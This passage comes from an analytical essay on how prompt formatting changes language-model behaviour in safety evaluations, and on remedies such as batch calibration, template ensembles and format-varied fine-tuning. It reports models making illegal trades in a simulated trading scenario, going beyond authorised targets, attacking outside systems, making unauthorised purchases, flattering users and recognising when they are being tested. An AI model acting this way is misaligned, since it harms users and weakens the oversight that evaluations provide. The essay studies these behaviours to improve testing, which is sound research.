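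Libert and Henselmans (2026) examined this in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, a follow-up that Aithos released on 30 January 2026. They compared the original with 200 rewrites: 50 much shorter, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They tested each model 100 times on each version. The results for three of the models show how much the models differed.

| Model | Much shorter versions | Published version | Much longer versions |
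|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1% | over 85% | high but variable |
| Qwen 3 | about 0% | about 31% | close to 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Aithos' full account, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, argues that exposure to the published scenario may have created a blind spot in Llama and Qwen. (According to one passage, Llama refused almost all of the much longer versions, but this contradicts the account's more detailed results.) If a model is continuing a story from its training data, its violation rate is a poor guide to what it would do in an unfamiliar case.

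The length of the rewrites could also explain the result. A much shorter version has less room to describe the firm's troubles, and the original study found that pressure affects the decision. Shortening the scenario may therefore remove some of that pressure, even if it keeps the central choice.

Results from older models also complicate the idea that models recognise the published prompt. Claude Haiku 3 and Qwen 2 broke the law most often when the prompt was close to the published version, and Aithos acknowledges that this happened even in models whose training data predated the scenario, so they can't have memorised it. Scheurer and colleagues may simply have written an unusually effective prompt. Researchers tend to publish scenarios that produce striking behaviour, so an average rewrite would probably produce less of it. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, a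 shorter account of the follow-up, leaves the cause open.

Recognition could still explain why the published version had such a strong effect on newer models. But it can't explain all sensitivity to wording, because paraphrases also changed models' choices in the later chemical-leak, upgrade and privacy scenarios, which were new.

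## What a test in one format says about a deployed model

Developers test a model before release, and they and their customers treat good results as a reason to rely on it. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page from September 2026, OpenAI told customers they could delegate tasks with greater confidence. Part of its evidence was a test with very hard or impossible tasks, in which the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

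Applying a test result to everyday use assumes that the model will treat a user's prompt the way it treated a test prompt with the same meaning. Format sensitivity makes that assumption less reliable. Even a test with thousands of questions often puts them all in one format, while users write in thousands of formats. Adding questions makes the result more precise only for the format tested.

A test in one format can make a deployed model look more or less reliable than it is. A tester may happen to choose a format in which a usually reliable model fails. The published trading scenario, for example, produced more illegal trades than its altered versions did on average.

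### How often one format misses a problem

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 per cent of formats and behaves well in all the others. A tester who picks one format at random will miss the problem 97 per cent of the time, however many questions the test contains. If the share of bad formats is p and the tester tries n formats, the chance of finding at least one bad format is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten formats this is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent.

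| Formats tested | Chance of finding the problem | Share of bad formats that a clean result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | up to 95% |
| 10 | 26% | up to 26% |
| 30 | 60% | up to 10% |
| 100 | 95% | up to 3% |

The last column is for a tester who sees no failures and doesn't know p. It gives the largest share of bad formats that would still produce no failures at least 5 per cent of the time. When only one format is tested, that share is 95 per cent, so seeing no failures rules out very little.

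The calculation assumes that each format gives a fixed result, which real models don't guarantee. In *PARSE*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Lacalamita (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini for ten film recommendations and repeated each prompt ten times at temperature 0. The overlap between lists averaged 0.90, where 1 means identical. The average would be 0.90 if about half the pairs of lists were identical and the rest differed by one film. With some newer models, testers can't rely on a temperature setting. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic tells developers to leave it out for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026.

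Random variation makes problems harder to find. Suppose the model misbehaves in only one run out of five, even in the bad formats. With one run per format, a tester would find the problem 6 per cent of the time by trying ten formats and 45 per cent of the time by trying a hundred. With 1,000 runs, the tester would find it 99.8 per cent of the time by trying 1,000 formats once each, but only 93 per cent by trying 100 formats ten times each. After seeing a failure, the tester would still have to repeat that prompt to learn whether the format or chance was responsible.

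The calculation also assumes that the tester draws formats at random, in proportion to how often people use them. Ten tidy templates written by one researcher don't meet that assumption, and the model may behave well in all of them because they are similar.

Bad formats may also resemble the model's training data. Earlier research had found that a model trained to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested versions of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and found that they gave more such answers when the prompt resembled their training data. Versions trained on secure code gave almost none in any format. One prompt template imitated code for Flask, a Python tool for building websites. This changes more than the format, because it surrounds the question with other material. The researchers had also deliberately trained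 the models on insecure code. Still, a thousand prompts drawn from ordinary conversations might not include a prompt like this.

### Fourteen models and 26 variations

The simulated trader was a single scenario. In July 2026 a team on ARENA, a training programme for AI safety research, ran a broader test of how rephrasing affects a model's conduct. They used two existing tests, one for honesty and one for attempts to persuade the user, and wrote their own for flattery. GPT-4o-mini produced 26 variations of the prompts, with changes ranging from formatting and typos to tone. Fourteen models answered them, and model judges scored the answers as yes or no for honesty and persuasion and from 0 to 1 for flattery.

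The team found no clear trend with model capability or depth of change, although they had expected more capable models to be steadier and deeper changes to have larger effects than superficial ones. In the flattery test, varying the prompt shifted almost every model's score more than repeating the original prompt did. The same was true of most models in the other two tests, but less clearly.

The lack of a trend is weak evidence that no trend exists, because the project was small. The team spent five days on it and about 80 dollars on the final run. They used two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for flattery, with 20 runs of each base prompt and four of each variation. For a yes-or-no result with a true rate of 50 per cent, the standard error of four runs is

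√(0.5 × 0.5 / 4) = 0.25

or 25 percentage points. With four runs, the score can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Even if a variation had no effect, all four answers would match 12.5 per cent of the time, which would look like a shift of 50 points. Pooling two base prompts gives eight runs and a standard error of about 18 points, still too large to detect most of the effects the team was looking for.

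The standard error is smaller when a model nearly always gives the same answer, and many of the scores were near 0 or 1. But a model that is already honest in every run can't score higher, so the test can't detect a change toward more honesty.

Averaging over the 14 models reduces random error, but it can't make up for having so few base prompts. If a variation made models less honest on both honesty prompts, the cause could be specific to those two scenarios. The team acknowledges this limit.

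The flattery result is stronger because it appeared in almost every model. But it compares absolute changes, which random variation makes positive even when the prompt has no effect. Averages over four runs also vary more than averages over 20, so the comparison is fair only if both sides use the same number of runs.

The most consistent single effect came from presenting the request as hypothetical, which made models flatter the user more. That framing also changes the meaning of the request, so the effect doesn't show that models respond to formatting. Less capable models changed more, mainly because of the weaker Llama models. With 26 variations and three tests, about four of the 78 average effects would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, so an effect picked out after seeing the results needs a new test.

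### Personality questionnaires

Some researchers have gone beyond predicting behaviour and used questionnaires to attribute personalities or values to models. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether trivial changes to the prompt change the answers. They asked 17 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, whether they agreed with each of 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires covering 115 traits. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No", at temperature 0.

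The standard prompt had three parts, labelled "Statement:", "Question:" and "Answer:", with a line break after each colon and between the parts. The researchers changed the spacing after the colon, the characters between the parts, or the punctuation at the end. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed the same for five of the models.

| Change | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | FLAN-T5-XL | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
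|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the colon | 80 | 86 | 99 | 94 | 94 |
| One space after the colon | 77 | 84 | 100 | 92 | 93 |
| Two slashes between the parts | 66 | 83 | 96 | 92 | 93 |
| Three hash signs between the parts | 85 | 95 | 98 | 93 | 91 |
| Question mark at the end instead of a colon | 33 | 8 | 96 | 84 | 88 |

Some of the low figures come from replies that were neither "Yes" nor "No". With the question mark, only 30 per cent of Llama-2-13B-Chat's replies were valid, but 94 per cent of Llama-2-7B-Chat's were. About 61 per cent of the 7B model's answers must therefore have switched from one option to the other, whereas choosing at random would have switched only half. The question mark apparently pushed the model towards one option, whatever the statement said.

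Other models stopped giving valid replies. When the prompt ended in a space after the colon, Falcon-7B's share of valid replies fell from 100 per cent to zero. This looks like the trailing-space problem described earlier.

Despite GPT-4's reassuring figures, one changed answer can move a trait's score by about a sixth of its range, because each trait has only about six statements on average. If changes were spread evenly, the question mark would alter at least one answer for just over half of the traits. Some of GPT-4's changes may be run-to-run variation.

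A stable answer may not reveal a trait either. A model that agrees with both "I enjoy parties" and "I dislike parties" has not shown that it is outgoing. Shu and colleagues also reversed the meaning of each statement, so a consistent model should have reversed its answer. Ten of the 15 models they compared did about as well as chance or worse. BLOOMZ-1B1, for example, kept at least 95 per cent of its answers under every change of format but often failed to reverse them when the meaning was reversed.

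Other research had found that models answer different questions about the same trait consistently. Both results can be true, because a model could answer like an extrovert throughout one questionnaire and like an introvert throughout the same questionnaire with different punctuation, and each set of answers would look like a personality. To attribute extroversion to the model itself, a researcher would need similar scores across formats, sensible answers to reversed statements, and evidence that the scores predict what the model does elsewhere.

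These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but developers still ask models about themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos rated its own circumstances very consistently across repeated interviews. Repeating the interviews tests whether the ratings vary from run to run, but not whether they would change if the questions were formatted differently. Mythos's answers also often included the caveat that they might be positive only because of its training.

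### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, is more cautious than the launch page. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Astra never attacked the decoy systems in the hacking test, but OpenAI notes that the test used only two decoys, in unusually difficult challenges.

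The card includes several comparisons between prompts, but these change the content of the instructions rather than their formatting. In simulated workplaces, adding a policy on when to ask for the user's approval reduced the share of cases in which Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent.

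The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack outside software projects during a simulated hacking exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Attacks should become rarer when the instructions are clearer, but two attacks after a clear prohibition are still a failure. The alignment section has no comparison that changes only letter case, spacing or punctuation, so it doesn't show how stable its zero results are across formats.

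Anthropic also compares different instructions. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions Anthropic uses in its own app, and Anthropic had reported the same for Claude Opus 5 in July. Neither the summary nor the table of contents of the card for Fable and Mythos 5.1 mentions a test of prompt format, though the 200-page document may still contain one.

One OpenAI test comes close to sampling the formats people use. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra continue from there in a simulated environment. The prompts therefore contain the employees' own spacing, capitals and pasted text. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations, or 0.063 per cent, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It flagged neither model at the highest level of severity.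 By the same calculation as in the table of formats, finding no cases at that level in so many tasks rules out a rate above about 1 in 18,000, provided the monitor would have caught every case.

That is much better evidence about the employees' use of the model than any single template could provide. It is weaker evidence about customers, as OpenAI acknowledges, because their tasks and habits differ. It also can't show whether format caused any of the 34 flags. To find out, OpenAI would have to rerun those tasks, and some that raised no flag, with only the format changed.

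Developers already report worst cases when the changes to a prompt are deliberate attacks. OpenAI reports the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts to plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads would succeed. That chance was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could report the chance of at least one failure across 15 ordinary formats in the same way.

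The September cards no longer describe the newest models. TecAdmin lists Claude Fable 5.2, three Gemini 4 models and GPT-6.2 Astra, all released between 9 and 18 November 2026.

### Fixed templates, averages and newer models

A company that builds a product on a model can choose one prompt template and keep it, and users never see its separators and labels. If the company tests that exact template, it doesn't matter that the model would fail with different ones. A fixed template removes many of the changes that Sclar and colleagues studied, but other people's text still goes into it.

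```
Answer the customer using the document below.        fixed
Document: {text retrieved from the company's files}  varies
Customer: {whatever the customer types}              varies
Answer:                                              fixed
```

Keeping the prompt template constant doesn't remove variations in the text inserted into it. A retrieved contract may have whole clauses in capitals, and text copied from a PDF may have a line break in the middle of every sentence. Customers' messages also vary in how they are typed, as the patients' messages did. The company can test these variations too, ideally with a sample of real documents and messages.

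A company may also have to move its template to a new model when the developer retires the old version. Good formats transferred poorly between models in Sclar and colleagues' tests, so the company then needs to retest the template.

An average over formats can be enough for many uses. Someone who uses a model to sort 100,000 product reviews, for example, cares about the overall error rate, which stays the same if a change of format corrects as many answers as it spoils. But a test in one format doesn't measure that average, and two models with the same average can fail in different ways. Suppose one model always misbehaves in 3 per cent of formats and never in the others, while another misbehaves in 3 per cent of runs whatever the format. If people use all formats equally, both models have an average failure rate of 3 per cent. A hundred runs in one random format would have a 95 per cent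 chance of revealing the second model's problem, but only a 3 per cent chance of revealing the first's.

With the first model, someone who always writes in one of the bad formats would see a failure every time and most people would never see one, while with the second, everyone would occasionally see one. This difference matters most when a single failure can do serious harm, as with an illegal trade or advice that keeps a patient from seeing a doctor.

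Measuring only one average can miss a change in a model's output, as Lacalamita's tests of film recommendations show. Adding spaces to the request had no statistically significant effect on the average rating of the films GPT-4o-mini recommended. But the films averaged about 16 per cent more votes on the film site IMDb, so the model had shifted towards more popular titles. With Llama 3.2 3B, the recommended films had about five times as many votes, a shift roughly 30 times the typical run-to-run variation. The edits were severe, altering more than half the characters in 15 per cent of the words. The thesis tested only older, mostly small models, so it gives no estimate for current ones.

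*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of models that score transcripts, found that changing the prompt typically had a small effect, but that the plausible values extended much higher. The study interprets this as a sign that prompts can occasionally cause large errors, but it could also mean that the data left the size of the effect uncertain. The prompts differed in more than format, so the result is only indirect evidence about format.

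Newer models may be less sensitive to format. Padding the prompt barely affected the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, some of the simulated traders never broke the law, and Astra did better than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's alignment tests. These are good reasons to expect smaller effects than in the models of 2023, but they don't show that format has no effect on rare misbehaviour, which a test of accuracy doesn't measure and a test in one format would usually miss.

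Tests may also be less representative for newer models, which more often recognise that they are being tested. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. OpenAI found a similar drop in serious flags when it left out the tasks where either model's reasoning showed these signs. This is reassuring, although a model can recognise a test without writing that down. If a prompt's layout is one of the clues, the test's format poorly represents the formats people use, and adding more questions in the same format won't correct that.

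## Attempts to make models ignore format

Testing a model in more formats can reveal format sensitivity but doesn't reduce it. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several proposed remedies under the same conditions, using eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The 52 tasks, 19 multiple-choice and 33 classification, came from the collection used by Sclar and colleagues. The formats again varied in letter case, spacing, separators and list labels.

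The researchers compared each remedy with an ordinary few-shot prompt containing two solved examples. For every task, they calculated the model's median accuracy across the formats and the spread of its accuracy across ten of them. They then tested whether the remedy significantly changed the model's average spread over the 52 tasks. This test shows how many models a remedy made less sensitive to format, but not by how much.

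### Batch calibration

A prompt's format can push a model towards one answer whatever the question. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to correct this without retraining the model or knowing the right answers. The method averages the probability the model gives each option over a batch of questions. For each question, it then divides each option's probability by that option's average and picks the option with the highest result.

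Suppose a model answers three yes-or-no questions. The average probability is 0.80 for "yes" and 0.20 for "no".

| Item | Yes | No | Yes ÷ 0.80 | No ÷ 0.20 | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.13 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.06 | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.75 | yes | no |

With two options, calibration moves the threshold for "yes" from a probability of 0.5 to the batch average. If that average is 0.80, an item gets "yes" only if its probability is higher than that.

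Suppose a second format divides the odds of "yes" by four on every item. The probabilities of "yes" fall to 0.69, 0.59 and 0.32, so without calibration the third answer changes from "yes" to "no". With calibration, the new dividing line is 0.53 and the answers are "yes", "yes" and "no", the same as in the first format. Seleznyov and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which exactly cancels a uniform change in the odds. Neither version can correct a format that pushes some items towards "yes" and others towards "no".

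Batch calibration did best of the remedies that leave the model unchanged. It raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread for six.

Calibration goes wrong when most of the correct answers are the same. If the correct answer to all three questions above is "yes", the model was right every time before calibration and is wrong on the third item afterwards. Unless all the probabilities are equal, at least one item must fall below the average, so calibration produces at least one "no". A confident model may avoid this problem. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 on 90 items and 0.01 on ten, the average is 0.89 and every answer stays the same. The errors occur on items where the common answer is correct but the model only weakly favours it.

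Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by removing items from each task until one answer was correct for 90 per cent of the remaining items. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every answer is correct and 0 when a model always gives the most common answer. The table gives each method's average rank by this score, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

| Method | Original tasks | One answer correct for 90% of items |
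|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary few-shot prompt | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template ensembles | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Batch calibration fell below the ordinary prompt in the ranking. The ranking is based on how well the methods classified the items, so it doesn't show whether calibration still reduced the spread.

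On their conference poster, Seleznyov and colleagues advise choosing a correction that accounts for the real balance of answers. Someone who knows that 90 per cent of the correct answers are "yes" could multiply the third item's two results by 0.9 and 0.1. The results would become 0.73 and 0.18, and the answer would return to "yes". But this requires a good estimate of the balance, which may change over time.

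Batch calibration also works only when the software can compare the probabilities of a fixed list of answers. In the same study, format mattered least with this kind of scoring, and the accuracy of all eight models varied more across formats when they wrote their answers. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy had an average standard deviation across formats of 1.5 points when the software ranked the options by probability and 16 points when the model wrote its answers by greedy decoding.

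This seems to contradict Hua and colleagues, who found written answers steadier. But their judge accepted any wording with the right meaning, while Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match after standardising the text. Some of Gemma's variation may therefore come from correct replies in an unexpected form.

### Template ensembles and sensitivity-aware decoding

A template ensemble puts each question to the model in several formats, averages the probabilities of each answer and picks the answer with the highest average. Seleznyov and colleagues used an ensemble of five formats, which significantly reduced the spread for four of the eight models but lowered accuracy. When they examined the formats individually, they found that a single bad one could lower the whole ensemble's accuracy.

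For example, four formats might give "yes" a probability of 0.60 and the fifth only 0.05. The average is 0.49, so the ensemble answers "no", whereas a majority vote would give "yes" by four to one.

Seleznyov and colleagues tried majority voting on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, using ten of the tasks. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek, and accuracy rose by 0.1 points for both. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. These models were already much steadier than the small ones, but they still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Llama-3.1-8B had an average spread of 16.1 points on the same ten tasks.

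The study attributes voting's better accuracy to its lower sensitivity to one bad format. This is plausible, but the study reports averaging only for the small models and voting only for the large ones, so the difference could also come from the models. Voting also makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily correct. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in only two of the five formats, the vote will be wrong.

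Sensitivity-aware decoding penalises answers whose probability changes a lot when the prompt changes. Seleznyov and colleagues simplified an earlier version of the method. They replaced 15 per cent of the prompt's tokens with random ones, repeated this to see how much each answer's probability varied, and gave the answer this score:

score = 0.7 × probability − 0.3 × variance

Suppose answer A has a probability of 0.48 and a variance of 0.15, while answer B has a probability of 0.44 and a variance of 0.02. A scores 0.336 − 0.045 = 0.291 and B scores 0.308 − 0.006 = 0.302, so the software picks B even though the model assigns A a higher probability.

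This method ranked last in both columns of the table above. One likely reason is that random tokens damage the question's content as well as its appearance. A correct answer should depend on the content, so the penalty may fall on answers that are properly based on it.

### Fine-tuning on varied formats

Seleznyov and colleagues also trained the models on the same items in different formats. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The training data included up to 1,000 items from each of the 52 tasks, separate from the test items.

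Accuracy rose well above that of the other methods, but the spread narrowed significantly for only one model, widened for another, and showed no clear change for the remaining six. The accuracy gain probably came from practice on the same tasks with the correct answers, which the other methods did not have.

Two further experiments changed the training data. In the first, the test formats combined familiar labels, separators and spacing in ways that were new to the model. This had little effect on accuracy or robustness, perhaps because the training had done little to improve robustness anyway. In the second, the models trained on about 50,000 short-answer items from OpenHermes 2.5, a general instruction dataset, instead of items from the 52 tasks. Their accuracy fell below that of the ordinary few-shot prompt.

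A consistency penalty punishes a model for giving different output probabilities to two versions of a prompt. Every model the researchers tested with both this penalty and varied formats had a higher spread and lower accuracy than with varied formats alone.

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about templates that differ in wording and structure. The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with unfamiliar tasks and templates. They scored the written answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap. Training on many templates, with only one in each batch, raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on its worst template from 0.210 to 0.363. The consistency penalty and another specialised method rarely did better than simple schedules like this one. Even after training, the gap between the best and worst templates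 was still 40 to 57 per cent of the models' performance.

The other specialised method trains a model to give prompts with the same meaning similar internal representations. Liu and Chu had argued that the distance between these representations causes prompt sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh's master's thesis, gives reason to doubt that reducing the distance is enough. In Llama-3.2-1B, this kind of training made prompts with the same meaning cluster more closely (a measure of clustering rose from 0.21 to 0.61), but the model's answers became no steadier.

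### Resolving conflicts between templates

The thesis, submitted in July 2026, proposes changing how a model learns from several templates at once. During training, each template produces a gradient, which is used to make a small adjustment to every weight. Training normally averages the gradients, but for 57 per cent of the weights in Llama-3.2-1B, at least one template's gradient would increase the weight while another's would decrease it.

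Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest 20 per cent of the proposed weight changes from each template. For each weight, it then compares the total of the positive changes with the total of the negative ones and averages only the group with the larger total. If the proposed changes from three templates are +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, an ordinary average is +0.1. Prompt-TIES averages only the two positive changes, because their total of 0.6 exceeds 0.3, and changes the weight by +0.3. A second version, Prompt-DARE, discards proposed changes at random instead of by size.

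The thesis measures the variance in each question's score across templates, leaving out questions that the model gets wrong in every template. A question answered correctly in half the templates has a variance of 0.25. The table compares how Prompt-TIES and ordinary training on shuffled templates perform on unfamiliar tasks and templates.

| Model | Weights trained | Variance, ordinary | Variance, Prompt-TIES | Average score, ordinary | Average score, Prompt-TIES |
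|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | all | 0.114 | 0.067 | 0.522 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | all | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.548 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.658 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-8B | LoRA | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.599 | 0.550 |

For the two small models, variance roughly halved and the average score fell slightly. If every answer scored either 0 or 1, Llama-3.2-1B's variance would mean that two templates gave different results about 25 per cent of the time with ordinary training and 15 per cent with Prompt-TIES. One of the larger models benefited slightly and the other didn't benefit. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA reduced the benefit, because its added weights don't share a set of coordinates in which suggestions can be compared one by one. The larger models used LoRA and the smaller ones didn't, so the results can't show whether size also matters.

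The improvement also nearly disappears under probability scoring. Variance fell only from 0.165 to 0.151 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.064 to 0.063 for Qwen3-0.6B. The training therefore seems to have made the models' written answers more consistent, with less effect on how they rank the options. For a chatbot, consistency in written answers may be the more useful effect.

These results held for templates that weren't used in training, which is a stronger test than new questions in familiar templates. But the templates varied in wording and structure, so the thesis doesn't show whether the method would protect a model from a missing space or a label in capitals.

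### Training on several question types

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, with three paraphrases of each type. These changes are larger than changes to capital letters, spaces or punctuation. Their corpus contains 11,842 original questions in 142,104 versions.

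Liu and colleagues counted a question as solved in one type if the model answered at least two of the three paraphrases correctly. They measured consistency by dividing the number of questions the model solved in all four types by the number it solved in at least one. These are the results for GLM4-9B after all its weights were trained.

| Training | Solved in at least one type | Solved in all four | Consistency |
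|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| Every question in all four types | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| A random 30% of questions in all four types | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| The 30% with the most uneven results in all four types | 90.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| Multiple-choice only, as much data as the 30% versions | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The last row shows that additional training alone doesn't explain the gain in consistency. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result. The share of questions it solved in all four types rose from 6.7 to 13.4 per cent after full training, but only to 6.8 per cent after multiple-choice training. GLM4-32B solved 26.0 per cent in all four types before this training and 31.1 per cent afterwards. Both figures are higher than that of the trained 9-billion-parameter model.

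However, the share of questions that GLM4-9B solved in some types but not all rose from 64.6 to 72.6 per cent. Training helped it solve many more questions in at least one type, but the model solved most of these additional questions in only some types. Guessing also inflates the first column, since a model can often get a true-or-false question right by luck.

Every question type in the main test also appeared in training, so the results don't show whether consistency extends to a new type. A separate test, BIG-Bench Hard, used new, difficult tasks but the same question types. On it, full training raised GLM4-9B's accuracy by 0.9 points on multiple-choice questions, 1.2 on open-ended ones and 0.1 on true-or-false ones.

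Perfect consistency between question types would be a strange goal, because recognising the right answer in a list is easier than recalling it, for people as well as models. Changing the separator doesn't make a question easier in that way, so training that helps with question types may not help with separators.

### What the remedies cost

Many users reach a model only through an API, which lets their program send prompts and receive replies. They usually can't change the model's weights, and the API may not return the probabilities of possible answers.

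| Remedy | Extra computation | Access required | Works if the API returns only text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Almost none | Answer probabilities | No |
| Template ensemble with averaging | One run per format | Answer probabilities | No |
| Template ensemble with voting | One run per format | Written answers | Yes |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Several extra runs per question | Answer probabilities | No |
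| Training on varied formats, templates or question types | One round of training | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Only with such a service |
| Prompt-TIES | One round of training, with a separate gradient for each template | Weights | No |

Voting is the most widely usable of these methods, but asking each question in five formats costs about five times as much. It is also hard to apply to long answers. Software can count five "yes" or "no" answers, but five paragraphs of medical advice have no obvious majority unless someone first reduces each to a decision, such as whether to visit a clinic.

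Naming the delimiter in the prompt is a simpler option that works through any API. In Su and colleagues' tests, it raised average accuracy but didn't always narrow the spread in accuracy across delimiters. Byte-level models and repairs to prompt endings address problems with token boundaries, but most users can't add either to a model they reach through an API.

Training costs more at the start but adds no cost per question. Sadrieh and Štefánik contrast this with putting solved examples in the prompt, which makes every request longer. A company that answers millions of questions might therefore prefer training, although it would have to repeat the training when it adopts a new model. For a user with a few hundred questions, voting would probably be cheaper.

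### What a model would lose by ignoring format

A model that ignored all format would have no format sensitivity, but it would also fail at many ordinary tasks. Here is one.

```
Correct the capital letters in this sentence:
"the ferry leaves southampton on friday."
```

A model that treated capital and small letters as identical could not find capitalization mistakes or tell whether it had fixed them. It would miss the emphasis in "Do NOT delete the backup", and it could not distinguish the Python value `True` from `true`, which is normally an undefined name that causes an error. A model that ignored punctuation might change it when asked to quote a contract exactly, and one that ignored spaces could not tell whether an indented line of Python belongs inside a loop.

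Training on varied formats can teach a model to ignore differences that matter. If developers put whole prompts in lower case and reward the model for giving the same answer, they will teach it that programs containing `True` and `true` behave alike. Penalizing inconsistent answers would teach the same mistake more directly. Changing only the field labels and separators, as FormatSpread's grammar does, avoids most of this problem because the question and any code or quotation inside it stay the same.

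Spread and variance can't detect the loss, because both improve when a model's results change less. A test would also need pairs such as "They sent us troops" and "They sent US troops", where a small change of format should change the answer. Shu and colleagues used reversed questionnaire statements for a similar purpose.
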